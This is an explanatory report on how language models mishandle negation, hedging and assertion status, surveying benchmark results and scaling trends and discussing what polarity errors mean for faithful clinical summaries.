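# Negation, hedging and assertion status in language models, and what errors in them mean for faithful summaries

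## What negation, hedging and assertion status are, and when a summary is faithful

Negation is how a language denies things, and hedging is how a writer avoids full commitment to them. English does most of this work with small words and parts of words: "not", "no", "may", "possible", "un-". Language models, the software behind chatbots and automatic summaries, often mishandle them, and Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, call negation a longstanding challenge for such models. An invented clinical note of four sentences shows why that matters for a summary:

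> Denies chest pain. Possible pneumonia on X-ray. Mother had breast cancer. Return if fever develops.

The note names four medical problems but doesn't establish that the patient has any of them. Chest pain is absent, pneumonia is possible, and the breast cancer was the mother's. The fever is hypothetical, because the instruction only applies if one appears. A finding's assertion status is whether the text describes it as present, absent, possible, hypothetical, conditional, or belonging to someone else. These six values come from i2b2, a 2010 annotation project for hospital records.

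"Conditional" is the confusing label, because the last sentence of the note contains an "if" and still doesn't qualify. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a large set of tests on clinical text, uses "conditional" only for problems that the patient experiences in certain circumstances, and "hypothetical" for problems that the patient may develop later. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the conditional label with a man who gets short of breath on one flight of stairs. His breathlessness is real, but it occurs only when he climbs stairs. Kocaman and colleagues dropped the conditional label when they trained a language model on the task, because it was too easy to confuse with the hypothetical one.

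Now take one marker out of each sentence.

| Original | Status | Words lost | What a reader would now believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies chest pain | absent | "denies" | The patient has chest pain |
| Possible pneumonia on X-ray | possible | "possible" | The X-ray showed pneumonia |
| Mother had breast cancer | someone else's | "mother" | The patient had breast cancer |
| Return if fever develops | hypothetical | "if", "develops" | The patient has a fever |

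All four errors run in the same direction. *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives*, which describes a way of annotating French medical text, notes that presence is the only status that may have no marker, so a bare mention of a finding probably counts as present by default. A summary that drops the marker therefore states the finding as a fact about the patient.

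These markers are common. Tan and Blanco cite earlier counts that found negation in over 28% of sentences in books, 27% in conversations and over 13% in biomedical papers. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of question answering over hospital records, covers 3,943 links to clinical facts about 43 patients. Of these links, 618 (15.7%) had a status other than present, and 442 of the 618 were plain absences. Software that treated everything as present would therefore be right at most 84.3% of the time.

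### Cues, scope and polarity

A negation cue is a word or part of a word that negates. "Denies" is the only one in the example note. Tan and Blanco listed 214 cues, of which 167 use a prefix or suffix ("unable", "careless"), 36 are other single words ("not", "without", "forbid") and 11 are phrases ("no longer", "rather than"). Medical terms include others, such as "afebrile", where the prefix "a-" means "without" fever.

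By clinical convention, "denies chest pain" means the symptom is absent, although the phrase only reports what the patient told the doctor, and patients can be wrong. Kocaman and colleagues follow this convention when they use "patient denies nausea" as their example of an absent finding.

The scope of a cue or hedge is the stretch of text it applies to. In the note, the scope of "denies" covers "chest pain" and ends at the full stop. In *The BioScope corpus*, Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008) had linguists mark every cue and its scope in more than 20,000 medical and biological sentences. The scope was sometimes ambiguous. If a paper reports "no primary impairment" of a metabolic process, the process may be entirely normal, or it may be impaired for a secondary reason. Context seldom settled such cases, so the annotators followed a rule of marking the widest scope available.

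A summary can keep every cue and still get scope wrong. Suppose it merges the first two sentences of the note into "Denies chest pain or pneumonia". "Denies" now applies to both conditions, so the summary presents a possible diagnosis as ruled out.

Spotting a cue also doesn't settle what a sentence means. In one example from Vincze and colleagues, a radiologist "cannot" completely exclude swollen glands, so the sentence expresses doubt even though the cue is a negative word. In another of their examples, "not always" means "sometimes".

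Polarity is whether a statement affirms or denies something. A polarity error is an output that affirms what its source denies, or denies what its source affirms, such as "chest pain" for "denies chest pain". A hedge is wording that marks a claim as less than certain, such as "may", "possible" or "suggests". "Possible pneumonia", for example, neither affirms nor denies the disease. Losing a hedge is a different kind of error from flipping a negation. This report calls it modality hardening, which means stating something possible, planned or offered as fact or as done.

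### "Not likely" and "unlikely"

How much a negation denies depends on where the cue appears. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) contrasts "He doesn't speak English fluently" with "He speaks English, but not fluently". The first negates the whole sentence, and strictly it would still be true of a man who spoke no English. The second negates only "fluently" and asserts that he speaks English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) gives a pair that differs only in word order. "With no job will I be happy" means that no job will make the speaker happy, while "With no job I will be happy" means that the speaker will be happy without a job. In the clinical phrase "chest pain, not severe", the cue negates only the severity, so the chest pain is present.

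Negating a word with a prefix can make a stronger claim than negating it with "not". Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at about one in two. Then "pneumonia is likely" is false and "pneumonia is not likely" is true, but "pneumonia is unlikely" is also false, because an even chance is not a low one. Logicians call "likely" and "not likely" contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them must be true. "Likely" and "unlikely" are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. "Unlikely" therefore implies "not likely", but the reverse doesn't hold.

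The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a widespread tendency to hear a plain denial as the stronger opposite, so that "I don't like him" comes across as dislike rather than indifference. A summary that replaces "not likely" with "unlikely" changes the logical content, though many readers wouldn't notice. Whether a test should count that as an error is partly a matter of judgement, but replacing "not likely" with "likely" is clearly an error.

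### Faithful, true and complete

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. If a note records that a patient denies chest pain, "denies chest pain" is a faithful summary even if the patient does have chest pain and played it down. If the note says only that an X-ray shows possible pneumonia, "pneumonia on X-ray" is unfaithful, even if a second scan confirms the pneumonia the next week.

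Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, drew this distinction for one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One system gave the year of a London mayoral election as 2016, which was correct but did not appear in the article. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions when they improved the summary. That seems reasonable for news, but it is much harder to defend for a medical record, where the next clinician needs to know what the last one established. Over 90% of the material the systems added from outside the article was also wrong, though those systems are long obsolete and the percentage shouldn't be applied to current models.

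The same researchers separate errors that add outside material from errors that misrepresent material in the source. Dropping "denies" from "denies chest pain" misrepresents the source. The words "chest pain" still come from the note, so a check that only traces a summary's words back to the source will miss the error.

Omission is leaving out something the source establishes, and commission is adding or altering something in a way the source does not support. The distinction depends on the resulting meaning, so deleting words can cause either error. Deleting "Denies" from "Denies chest pain" is an error of commission, because the summary now contains a symptom that the patient denied. Deleting the whole phrase is an omission. A reader who sees no mention of chest pain doesn't know whether anyone asked about it and can ask again, but a reader who sees "chest pain" has no reason to ask and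 may order heart tests.

So the bigger deletion does less damage here, though that won't always be true. If a summary drops "Return if fever develops" from the instructions a patient takes home, someone with possible pneumonia may not know to come back. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited notes from AI scribes (software that drafts a clinical note from a consultation) and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. They class omissions, additions and wrong output separately. Commission, as defined above, includes both additions and wrong output.

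### How models produce text, and how they check it

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. After "Denies chest", most of the probability will probably fall on "pain". A program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the summary is complete. In basic training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers to minimise the sum of −log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) over an enormous body of text, where wᵢ is the token that really came next and p is the probability the model gave it. Every token has the same weight in that sum, so giving too little probability to "denies" adds no more to it than making the same mistake on "X-ray", although only "denies" reverses the finding. Maynez and colleagues point out that, in general, training summarisation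 systems to match reference summaries word by word doesn't necessarily reward faithfulness. Developers of current models also train them on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, which changes which outputs are likely, but the models still produce text one token at a time.

An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, which researchers call "neutral". For example, "The patient has chest pain" contradicts "Denies chest pain", and "The patient's mother had cancer" follows from "Mother had breast cancer". To check a summary, a developer uses the source as the first text and each sentence of the summary as the second, and flags whatever doesn't follow. Flagging only contradictions would miss errors that are labelled neutral. "The patient has pneumonia" goes further than "Possible pneumonia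 on X-ray" but doesn't contradict it. "The patient had breast cancer" doesn't contradict "Mother had breast cancer" either, since both could have had it. Checking in this direction also misses omissions, and would pass even a blank summary, because it tests only the sentences the summary contains.

The other common checker is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to check or score another model's output. It is more flexible than an entailment model, but it also has to interpret "denies" correctly, and that ability is in doubt in language models.

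### Three open questions

Whether these failures persist as models grow has to be tested, because there are reasons to expect either result. So and colleagues point out that "not good" appears in much the same contexts as "good", so a model that learns from context tends to represent the two alike. But "denies chest pain" and "chest pain" are followed by different sentences in real records, and training on prediction rewards a model for picking up the difference. The usual test is to ask the same question with and without a negation, as *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) does with material from six benchmarks on facts, logic and images. If a question has exactly one right answer, that answer becomes wrong when the question is negated. The answer change rate is the share of a model's initially correct answers that change under negation, so a model that ignored "not" would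 score near zero.

One way to check a summary is to give each finding a clinical label in the source and again in the summary, then compare the labels. With correct labels, this would catch every error in the table for the example note. Labels are not always as clear-cut as in that example, though. *A context-blocks model for identifying clinical relationships in patient records* includes a record in which a man denied chest pain, chest pressure, shortness of breath and "dyspnea on exertion" (breathlessness during effort). The first three are labelled "absent", but the last is labelled "conditional", even though he denied it too, because each finding gets only one label and the phrase "on exertion" took precedence over the denial.

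ROUGE, a long-standing metric that developers use to score summaries, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference text, so it can give a high score to a summary with polarity errors. Deleting "denies", "possible" and "mother" from the example note leaves 12 of its 15 words, all of which match the original. The damaged note scores about 0.89 out of 1 on single-word overlap, even though it now describes a patient with chest pain, pneumonia and a history of breast cancer. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores agreed with human judgements of faithfulness better than ROUGE did, but an entailment model can only help with polarity errors if it handles negation and hedging correctly.

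## How often models fail tests of negation, and what the tests measure

Published failure rates for negation run from 0% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the task. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) found both extremes in one model. BERT, released by Google in 2018, predicts a missing word from the words around it. Ettinger compared the probabilities it gave to two endings, "bird" and "tree", for short sentences such as "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...". BERT preferred the true ending in every sentence without "not" and in none with it, still rating "bird" above "tree" after "A robin is not a ...".

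Ettinger then tried a few sentences that psychologists had written to sound natural. After "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ...", the true ending is "easy" and the false one is "difficult". The larger of two BERT versions gave the higher probability to the true ending in all of the natural negated sentences, and the smaller version in 87.5%. Both versions again scored 0% on negated sentences that the psychologists had made less natural. The psychologists supplied only 16 items, so the exact percentages mean little. Ettinger suspects that BERT did better on the natural sentences because statements like the one about smokers are more common in its training text than statements like "a robin is not a tree".

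Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test. They took 42,867 fill-in-the-blank facts, added "not" or a similar word, and checked whether a model's top guess stayed the same. For "Birds cannot ...", BERT's top guess was still "fly". Depending on where the facts came from, the larger BERT kept its top guess in 0.3% to 54% of cases, and an older model called ELMo did so in up to 89%. A changed guess wasn't always a success. The 0.3% comes from birth dates, where the guesses were often nonsense. The models also had to guess even when they had no good answer.

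BERT could learn negation when trained on it directly. Kassner and Schütze trained a fresh copy on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It reproduced about 90% of the sentences it had seen but got only 20% of new ones right. After further training on sentences labeled "true" or "false", it classified every new sentence correctly.

García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, asked models to judge truth instead of filling blanks. They generated 381,300 sentences from WordNet, a database of how English words relate to each other, and about two thirds of the sentences contain a negation. Their models were open ones with 7 to 65 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Two of them show why a single accuracy figure can mislead:

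| Kind of sentence | Right answer | LLaMA 65B correct | Flan-T5-xxl correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills are commonly part of birds | True | 96.3% | 86.1% |
| Bills are never part of birds | False | 3.1% | 96.1% |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies | False | 1.3% | 94.6% |
| Bills are never part of human bodies | True | 99.3% | 6.2% |

LLaMA apparently answered "true" to almost everything. Flan-T5 did well on affirmative sentences but seems to have treated a negation as a sign that the sentence was false. It therefore scored 96% on negated sentences that were false, and would have done very well on a test made only of such sentences.

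### Asking for any city but Madrid

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models with pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" A model fails if it answers "Madrid" to both and passes if it switches to "Paris" for the second. The questions come from six benchmarks. PopQA and RippleEdits cover facts, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds cover reasoning about invented people and places, and GQA and PTR cover images.

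The researchers wrote grammatical rules that put "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question, which gave 126,756 pairs of original and negated questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI, then checked whether each negated question was grammatical, had one clear reading and negated the whole original question. The researchers dropped the 17% of pairs that failed a check and kept 105,048. Most rejected pairs used "never", which adds a meaning about time, as in "What is never the capital of India?"

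Yoon and colleagues scored the answers in three steps, and only pairs that passed one step went on to the next:

1. Did the model answer the original question correctly?
2. Did its answer change under negation? This step gives the answer change rate.
3. Was the new answer the right kind of thing, such as a city for a question about capitals?

| Model | Original questions correct | Answer changed | Original answer repeated |
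|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 37.4% |

The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, didn't stand out from the open models. When models changed their answer, the new answer was of the right kind 87% to 98% of the time. They usually failed by repeating the original answer, such as "Madrid".

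The percentages in the last two columns cover only the questions a model first got right, which were just over half of them for Claude Sonnet 5. The averages also give each benchmark equal weight, although SynthWorlds supplies less than 1% of the pairs. Both commercial models did worst on SynthWorlds, with answer change rates of 31.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 34.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. Without it, their averages would rise from 48.0% to 51.3% and from 60.3% to 65.3% respectively, so both models would still often repeat their original answers.

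GPT-5.6 Luna also judged all the answers, including its own. Three of the researchers checked a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers by hand, and their majority verdict on whether an answer was a repeat matched the judge's 98% of the time. Recognizing that two answers are the same is easy for a judge, so the model judging its own answers is probably a minor problem.

Yoon and colleagues found that, on average across the six open models, the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more it tended to repeat that answer when it was supposed to avoid it. This is surprising, because a model that is very sure the capital is Madrid should find it easy to avoid saying so. They measured confidence by the probability a model gave to its original answer. The strength and shape of the link varied from model to model.

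Models also had favourite answers to negated questions. A model that tends to say "Paris" whenever it is asked which city is not the capital of a country will seem to handle negation when the country is Spain, but fail when it is France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, answer change was lower when the favourite was also the original answer than when it wasn't. Some of the passes in the table may therefore come more from habit than from working out which answer the question excludes. The researchers' analysis of the models' internals supports this interpretation.

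### An odd question

"What is not the capital of Spain?" has thousands of right answers, and people rarely have a reason to ask it. A model trained to be helpful might treat the "not" as a mistake and give the capital. Yoon and colleagues don't test that explanation. Their checks didn't screen out strange questions either, because they instructed GPT-5.6 Luna to judge grammar and ignore how unusual a question would be in conversation.

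Models correcting a supposed slip by the user is unlikely to be the whole explanation. "By no means" is hard to type by accident, and a model that always corrected the slip would never change its answer, whereas all eight models changed theirs in at least a quarter of cases. But the test would also fail a model that understood "not" and guessed wrongly what the user wanted, and the answer change rate can't distinguish such a model from one that missed the word.

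The older tests have the same weakness. García-Ferrero and colleagues had two English speakers check 220 of their sentences. The speakers agreed with about 90% of the true and false labels, but one thought only 20% of the sentences were things a person might plausibly say, and the other thought 46% were. Ettinger's test compared two fixed endings for "A robin is not a ..." instead of scoring BERT's top guess, because so many words could follow.

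People also have trouble with these sentences, at least at first. Ettinger took the robin sentences from a 1983 experiment by Fischler and colleagues, who measured the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word that roughly indicates how well the word fits what the person expected. After "A robin is not a", the response still indicated that "bird" was the better fit, as BERT's predictions did.

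The N400 reflects an expectation that forms within half a second, but people with time to think don't conclude that a robin is not a bird. People's delay in processing negation is therefore a fair defence of a model that ranks "bird" above "tree" as the next word, but a weaker defence of one that gives "Madrid" as its final answer.

### Negating the wrong part

Some tests avoid the open-ended question by giving the model everything it needs. In *Thunder-NUBench*, So and colleagues show a model a sentence and four candidates, and ask which one negates it. Take one of their example sentences:

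> He submitted the report and attended the meeting.

The correct option negates the whole sentence, so here it would say that he failed to do at least one of the two things. The three wrong options are:

- a local negation, which negates only part of the sentence ("He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting")
- a contradiction, which conflicts with the original without using a negation, for example by changing a number or a name
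- a paraphrase, which means the same as the original.

Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B chose a wrong option 46% to 54% of the time, depending on the instructions and answer format, compared with 75% for random guessing. With five worked examples, its error rate fell to between 33% and 37%. Across all the settings So and colleagues analysed for this model, including after extra training, local negation accounted for 66% to 88% of its errors. Paraphrases accounted for at most 14%, so the model seldom confused a sentence with its denial.

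Sentences that join two clauses, like the one about the report, caused the most trouble. The wrong option there can't be true if the original is, but it also specifies which of the two things he failed to do. In a clinical summary, this mistake would turn "does not have both fever and cough" into "has a fever but no cough", which invents a fever. A model can make this mistake even when it interprets "not" correctly. People tested by So and colleagues did well on average, though not all of them found the distinctions easy.

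### When the answer is in the text

Checking a claim against a passage is closer to what a summary requires. *Negation: A Pink Elephant in the Large Language Models' Room?* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on this in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian. The models were given a short text and asked whether a statement was true according to it. Each statement came in two versions that differed only in a negation, such as "There is someone jumping" and "There isn't anyone jumping". The researchers removed cases that the text didn't settle, so exactly one statement in each pair was true.

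One of their measures is the share of pairs for which a model gave opposite answers to the two versions. Random guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 38% for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, to 95% for Llama 3 with 70 billion, each on one of the datasets. A pair also counts if the model got both versions wrong, so this measures consistency rather than accuracy.

The Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters gave opposite answers to 76% to 89% of pairs, depending on the dataset. In the test by Yoon and colleagues, a Llama model of the same size changed its answer only 29% of the time. The two measures aren't equivalent, and the versions of Llama may differ, but such a wide gap suggests that the results depend heavily on the task. When the relevant text is supplied, a model only has to compare two statements, rather than suppress a fact learned in training and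 find a replacement.

Most models were also more consistent on datasets of Wikipedia passages, which average about 52 words in the English source, than on datasets of image captions, which average 14. Vrabcová and colleagues attribute this to the Wikipedia texts being longer and more explicit, though the two groups also differ in subject matter and style. Their paper contradicts itself on differences between languages, calling them insignificant in one place and reporting a significant test in another, with models doing worst in Czech.

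### "Should" and "should not"

The most dramatic recent results come from moral dilemmas, which have no agreed right answer, so the test is whether a model stays consistent. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) put 14 dilemmas to 16 models. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The prompt contains either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and the model has to agree or disagree. Elkins and Chun count a model as endorsing the robbery if it agrees with "should" or disagrees with "should not".

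Across all the dilemmas, four small open models endorsed the action 24% of the time when the wording was "should" and 77% when it was "should not". The rate rose from 25% to 34% for the American commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% for a group of Chinese models, most of them commercial.

The small models agreed with "he should" in 24% of cases and disagreed with "he should not" in 77%, which means they agreed with "he should not" in 23%. Elkins and Chun call this blindness to negation. A model that ignored "not" would produce these numbers, but so would a model that habitually answered "disagree".

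Neither explanation fits every dilemma. In one about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, the small models endorsed firing 100% of the time under both wordings. Elkins and Chun describe this as ignoring the negation, but by their own scoring the models agreed with "should fire" and disagreed with "should not fire", so their answers were consistent.

Rejecting both statements can also be reasonable, since someone who thinks an action is allowed but not required should disagree with both "he should" and "he should not". Elkins and Chun recognise this, and had two people read 198 of the responses to find out what the models meant. Only one response took that position. But of the 102 responses that the scoring counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) weren't genuine, and in 25 of those the model's written reasoning opposed the action. The researchers then estimated that genuine endorsement across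 all 16 models was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not". So the rise disappears for the models as a whole when people read the answers. The sample is too small to give a precise replacement for the 77% for the four small models, whose answers and reasoning conflicted most often.

The figure is even higher, at 100%, for the compound wording "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". Elkins and Chun caution against attributing that result to negation. The sentence also emphasizes the daughter, adds a condition and changes what "should not" applies to. A model that disagrees with it may simply be endorsing the daughter's operation.

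### Could the models think first?

In most of these tests, models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Many current models can do so, which gives them a chance to correct a first guess that ignores "not".

| Test | What the model produced | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ettinger; Kassner and Schütze | Probabilities for a missing word | No |
| García-Ferrero and colleagues | "True" or "False", whichever was more probable | No |
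| Vrabcová and colleagues | "True" or "False", to complete a prepared answer | No |
| So and colleagues | Probabilities for four sentences, or a letter from A to D | None when scored by probability |
| Yoon and colleagues | A short answer | Not stated for the commercial models |
| Elkins and Chun, *Framing Instability* | "Agree" or "disagree", then an explanation | Only in models that reason before they respond |

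The gap matters most for Yoon and colleagues' figures, which cover the newest models. If GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered without reasoning first, users who turn reasoning on may see fewer failures. If the models did reason, repeating "Madrid" in 40% to 52% of cases is a more serious finding.

The moral dilemmas offer some evidence on how much reasoning helps. Elkins and Chun tested two variants of xAI's Grok 4.1 and measured how far endorsement swung across four wordings of each dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 1. The swing was 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it, a drop of 57%. In a companion audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), they told all 23 models to think through the ethics before deciding, but the average swing was still 0.52. Reasoning variants were steadier than their plain counterparts in only some cases. Both audits include the compound wordings in these scores,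 so the swings don't measure negation alone.

### Why these are not error rates for summaries

Summarising "Denies chest pain" ought to be much easier for a model than answering "What is not the capital of Spain?" The question requires the model to recall Madrid, rule it out and produce another city. It can summarise "Denies chest pain" by copying the three words, because the source already attaches the negation to the right symptom.

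The rates would transfer badly to summaries, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose GPT-5.6 Luna reversed 52% of the negated findings it summarised, and a note listed ten symptoms that the patient denied. If the errors were independent, only 0.48¹⁰ of summaries, or fewer than one in a thousand, would report all ten correctly. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, 68.7% of notes from AI scribes had no verified failure of any kind. The comparison is loose because those products use other models and start from a conversation, but the gap is far too large for these differences to explain.

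A model could also pass every test above and still make errors that occur in summaries. None of the tests requires a model to shorten text, and in doing so it may drop a "denies" or wrongly apply one "no" to two findings. Summarizing a long record may also mean reconciling a symptom on one page with its denial on another.

The link between confidence and repetition might also hold in summaries. Consider a record of a heart attack in a patient who denied chest pain. Most notes about heart attacks mention chest pain, so the source contradicts what a model strongly predicts, much as it does with Madrid. If the weakness appears in summaries at all, it is likely to appear with unusual denials like this one, which are also where a clinician most needs the summary to be right. This is a guess by analogy, because none of these researchers tested it. They could do so by planting unexpected denials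 in source notes and counting how many the summaries reverse.

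## Whether larger and newer models handle negation better

Negation has a reputation as a problem that bigger models don't fix. People who call it "scale-resistant" can mean any of three things:

- scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling
- scores stay flat as models grow
- scores rise, but even the best models still make errors.

If scores on negation fall as models get larger, a smaller model would be safer for summarising records. If scores rise but errors remain, a larger model is the better choice, but somebody still has to check its output.

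### How knowing less can help

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, found that as models grew, scores fell in some cases and stayed flat in others. For one test, they gave unfinished sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ..." to several sizes of GPT-Neo, an open model, and listed the words that would make each sentence false, such as "painkiller" and "medicine". Their error score was the share of the model's top guesses that appeared on the list, weighted by its confidence in each guess. The error score stayed below 0.15 at every size, but it was lowest for the smallest version, with 125 million parameters, and rose as the models grew.

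The smallest version's result doesn't show that it can process "isn't", because any word that isn't on the list counts as a pass, including nonsense. A model can also avoid "painkiller" because it hasn't learned what ibuprofen is. Truong and colleagues link the trend to larger models memorising more of their training text.

The flat scores came from tests of entailment and of telling synonyms from antonyms. On the synonym-antonym test, GPT-Neo stayed near chance (50%) at every size. On entailment, only models with instruction tuning (further training on examples of instructions and good responses) beat chance. One of these models, Flan-T5-xxl, still handled negation badly in the test by García-Ferrero and colleagues, where it seemed to treat any negation as a sign that a sentence was false.

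### One test, three trends

In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) found every possible trend in performance as models got larger on a single dataset, NeQA. It consists of negated two-option questions, such as "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of?", with the options "speed" (correct) and "force". The researchers tested four model families, prompting each in three ways.

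Accuracy fell with model size in three of the four families when the prompt contained only the question, but rose in all four when it included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3 showed every pattern. As model size increased, its accuracy fell with the question alone, fell and then recovered when the prompt included a hint, and rose with the worked examples.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by splitting the task into two skills. Answering the plain question improved fairly steadily with size, while registering the negation stayed poor up to a certain size and then improved steeply. Better prompts and better model families moved that turning point to smaller sizes.

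A simplified version shows how two improving skills can produce a falling score. Let q be the chance that a model answers the plain question correctly, and n the chance that the negation registers. If it registers, the model picks the option it would have rejected in the plain question, and is right with probability q. If it doesn't, the model gives its plain answer, which is right only if it was wrong about the plain question, with probability 1 − q. Overall:

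accuracy = nq + (1 − n)(1 − q)

The numbers below are made up to illustrate the effect.

| Model | Plain question correct (q) | Negation registers (n) | Accuracy on the negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The medium model is better than the small one at both skills but scores 14 points lower. For a fixed n, each extra point of q changes accuracy by 2n − 1 points. When n is below one half, this change is negative, so a model that usually misses the "not" makes more errors as its knowledge improves. A falling score is therefore weak evidence that larger models are worse at negation itself. The same reasoning applies to the ibuprofen test.

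The trends in NeQA are probably exaggerated, though. Each is based on 100 questions, which the researchers drew from a pool where larger models clearly did better on the plain version. If a model ignores negation, its score on questions like these will fall as it grows. The split is also less clear inside a real model, because the model can detect a negation without changing its answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that open models can answer wrongly even though some of their components process negation correctly.

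Two years later, some of the same researchers ran a similar test with questions about images. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models and reports "a hint of" the same fall and recovery. The best model, Qwen2-VL with 72 billion parameters, answered 92.2% of plain questions and 72.7% of negated ones correctly. Under the simplified formula, those figures imply that the model took the negation into account about 77% of the time. The researchers themselves scored 89% on a sample of 100 negated questions, and attributed their errors to a lack of specialist knowledge and a few faulty questions.

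### Newer families

The answer change rate largely avoids the problem with the formula, because it counts only questions that a model first answered correctly. Yoon and colleagues found that it rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 family, from 39.1% at 4 billion parameters to 47.4% at 12 billion and 62.6% at 27 billion. But on the PhantomWiki questions, which are about invented people, the rate fell from 66.4% to 50.4% before rising to 70.1%.

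Newer open models also did better at similar sizes. On the four benchmarks without images, the rate averages 29% for Llama 3.1 8B, 46% for OLMo 3 7B and 49% for Qwen3.5 9B, listed in order of release. Three models from three developers are weak evidence for a trend. It also doesn't extend to the commercial models, since Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna both scored below the largest Gemma 3.

Size helps more clearly when the model has a text to check against. Vrabcová and colleagues set out to retest the claim by Truong and colleagues that size makes no difference. They measured how often a model gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation, and the range across their datasets was:

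| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3B, 8B, 70B) | 49–81% | 76–89% | 79–95% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B, 7B, 72B) | 38–65% | 71–90% | 70–93% |

Most of the gain came from scaling up the smallest models. Qwen improved greatly between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but barely improved with a further tenfold increase. In a third family, a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model did worse than a 12-billion one on several datasets. Vrabcová and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may explain why their results differ from the earlier ones, since all their models were instruction-tuned and most of those tested by Truong and colleagues were not.

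However, inverse scaling still appears in newer models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about words like "probably" and "might". In one question, the model is told that someone will probably come to a party and asked whether it is true that this person might come. The negated version asks whether that is *false*, so the right answer changes from yes to no. The researchers turned step-by-step reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, wherever they could.

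Their results for valid and invalid inferences, averaged with equal weight, give these scores for three families, from the smallest model to the largest:

| Family | Sizes | Plain questions correct | Negated questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 55, 53, 44, 63, 81% | 44, 48, 56, 42, 40% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 51, 49, 73, 66, 60, 82% | 52, 47, 39, 42, 55, 54% |
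| Gemma 4 | E2B, E4B, 12B, 31B | 72, 66, 85, 98% | 41, 47, 51, 57% |

(The "E" marks an effective size, which is smaller than the full parameter count.)

As model size increases, Gemma 3 gets worse on negated questions from 4 billion parameters upward, Qwen 3 gets worse and then recovers, and Gemma 4 improves throughout. NeQA produced much the same three patterns in 2023. Several of the small models gave mostly the same answer whatever the question, and Qwen 3 0.6B nearly always answered "yes", so the small models' scores near 50% don't show competence. But the largest Gemma 4 model answered 98% of plain questions correctly and only 57% of negated ones, which looks like a serious weakness.

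### "Is it not correct that ...?"

Part of that weakness comes from the wording of the questions. Hasan and colleagues negated them in five ways. Across all the models, accuracy was 29% for "Does it not follow that ...?" and between 49% and 58% for the other four wordings.

A further test compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid" in otherwise identical questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 78.5% right with the prefixed words and 17.5% with "not". Its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

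A score of 17.5% is too low to be the result of guessing. It suggests that the model consistently read the question differently from how the researchers intended, perhaps as a request for confirmation. A lawyer who asks "Is it not correct that you were at the party?" expects a "yes" from someone who was there. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. The four models that did slightly better with "not" all have 3 billion parameters or fewer, while Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and the two largest Gemma 4 models each lost more than 50 points. Some of the apparent failure in larger models may therefore reflect a better grasp of how people use such questions.

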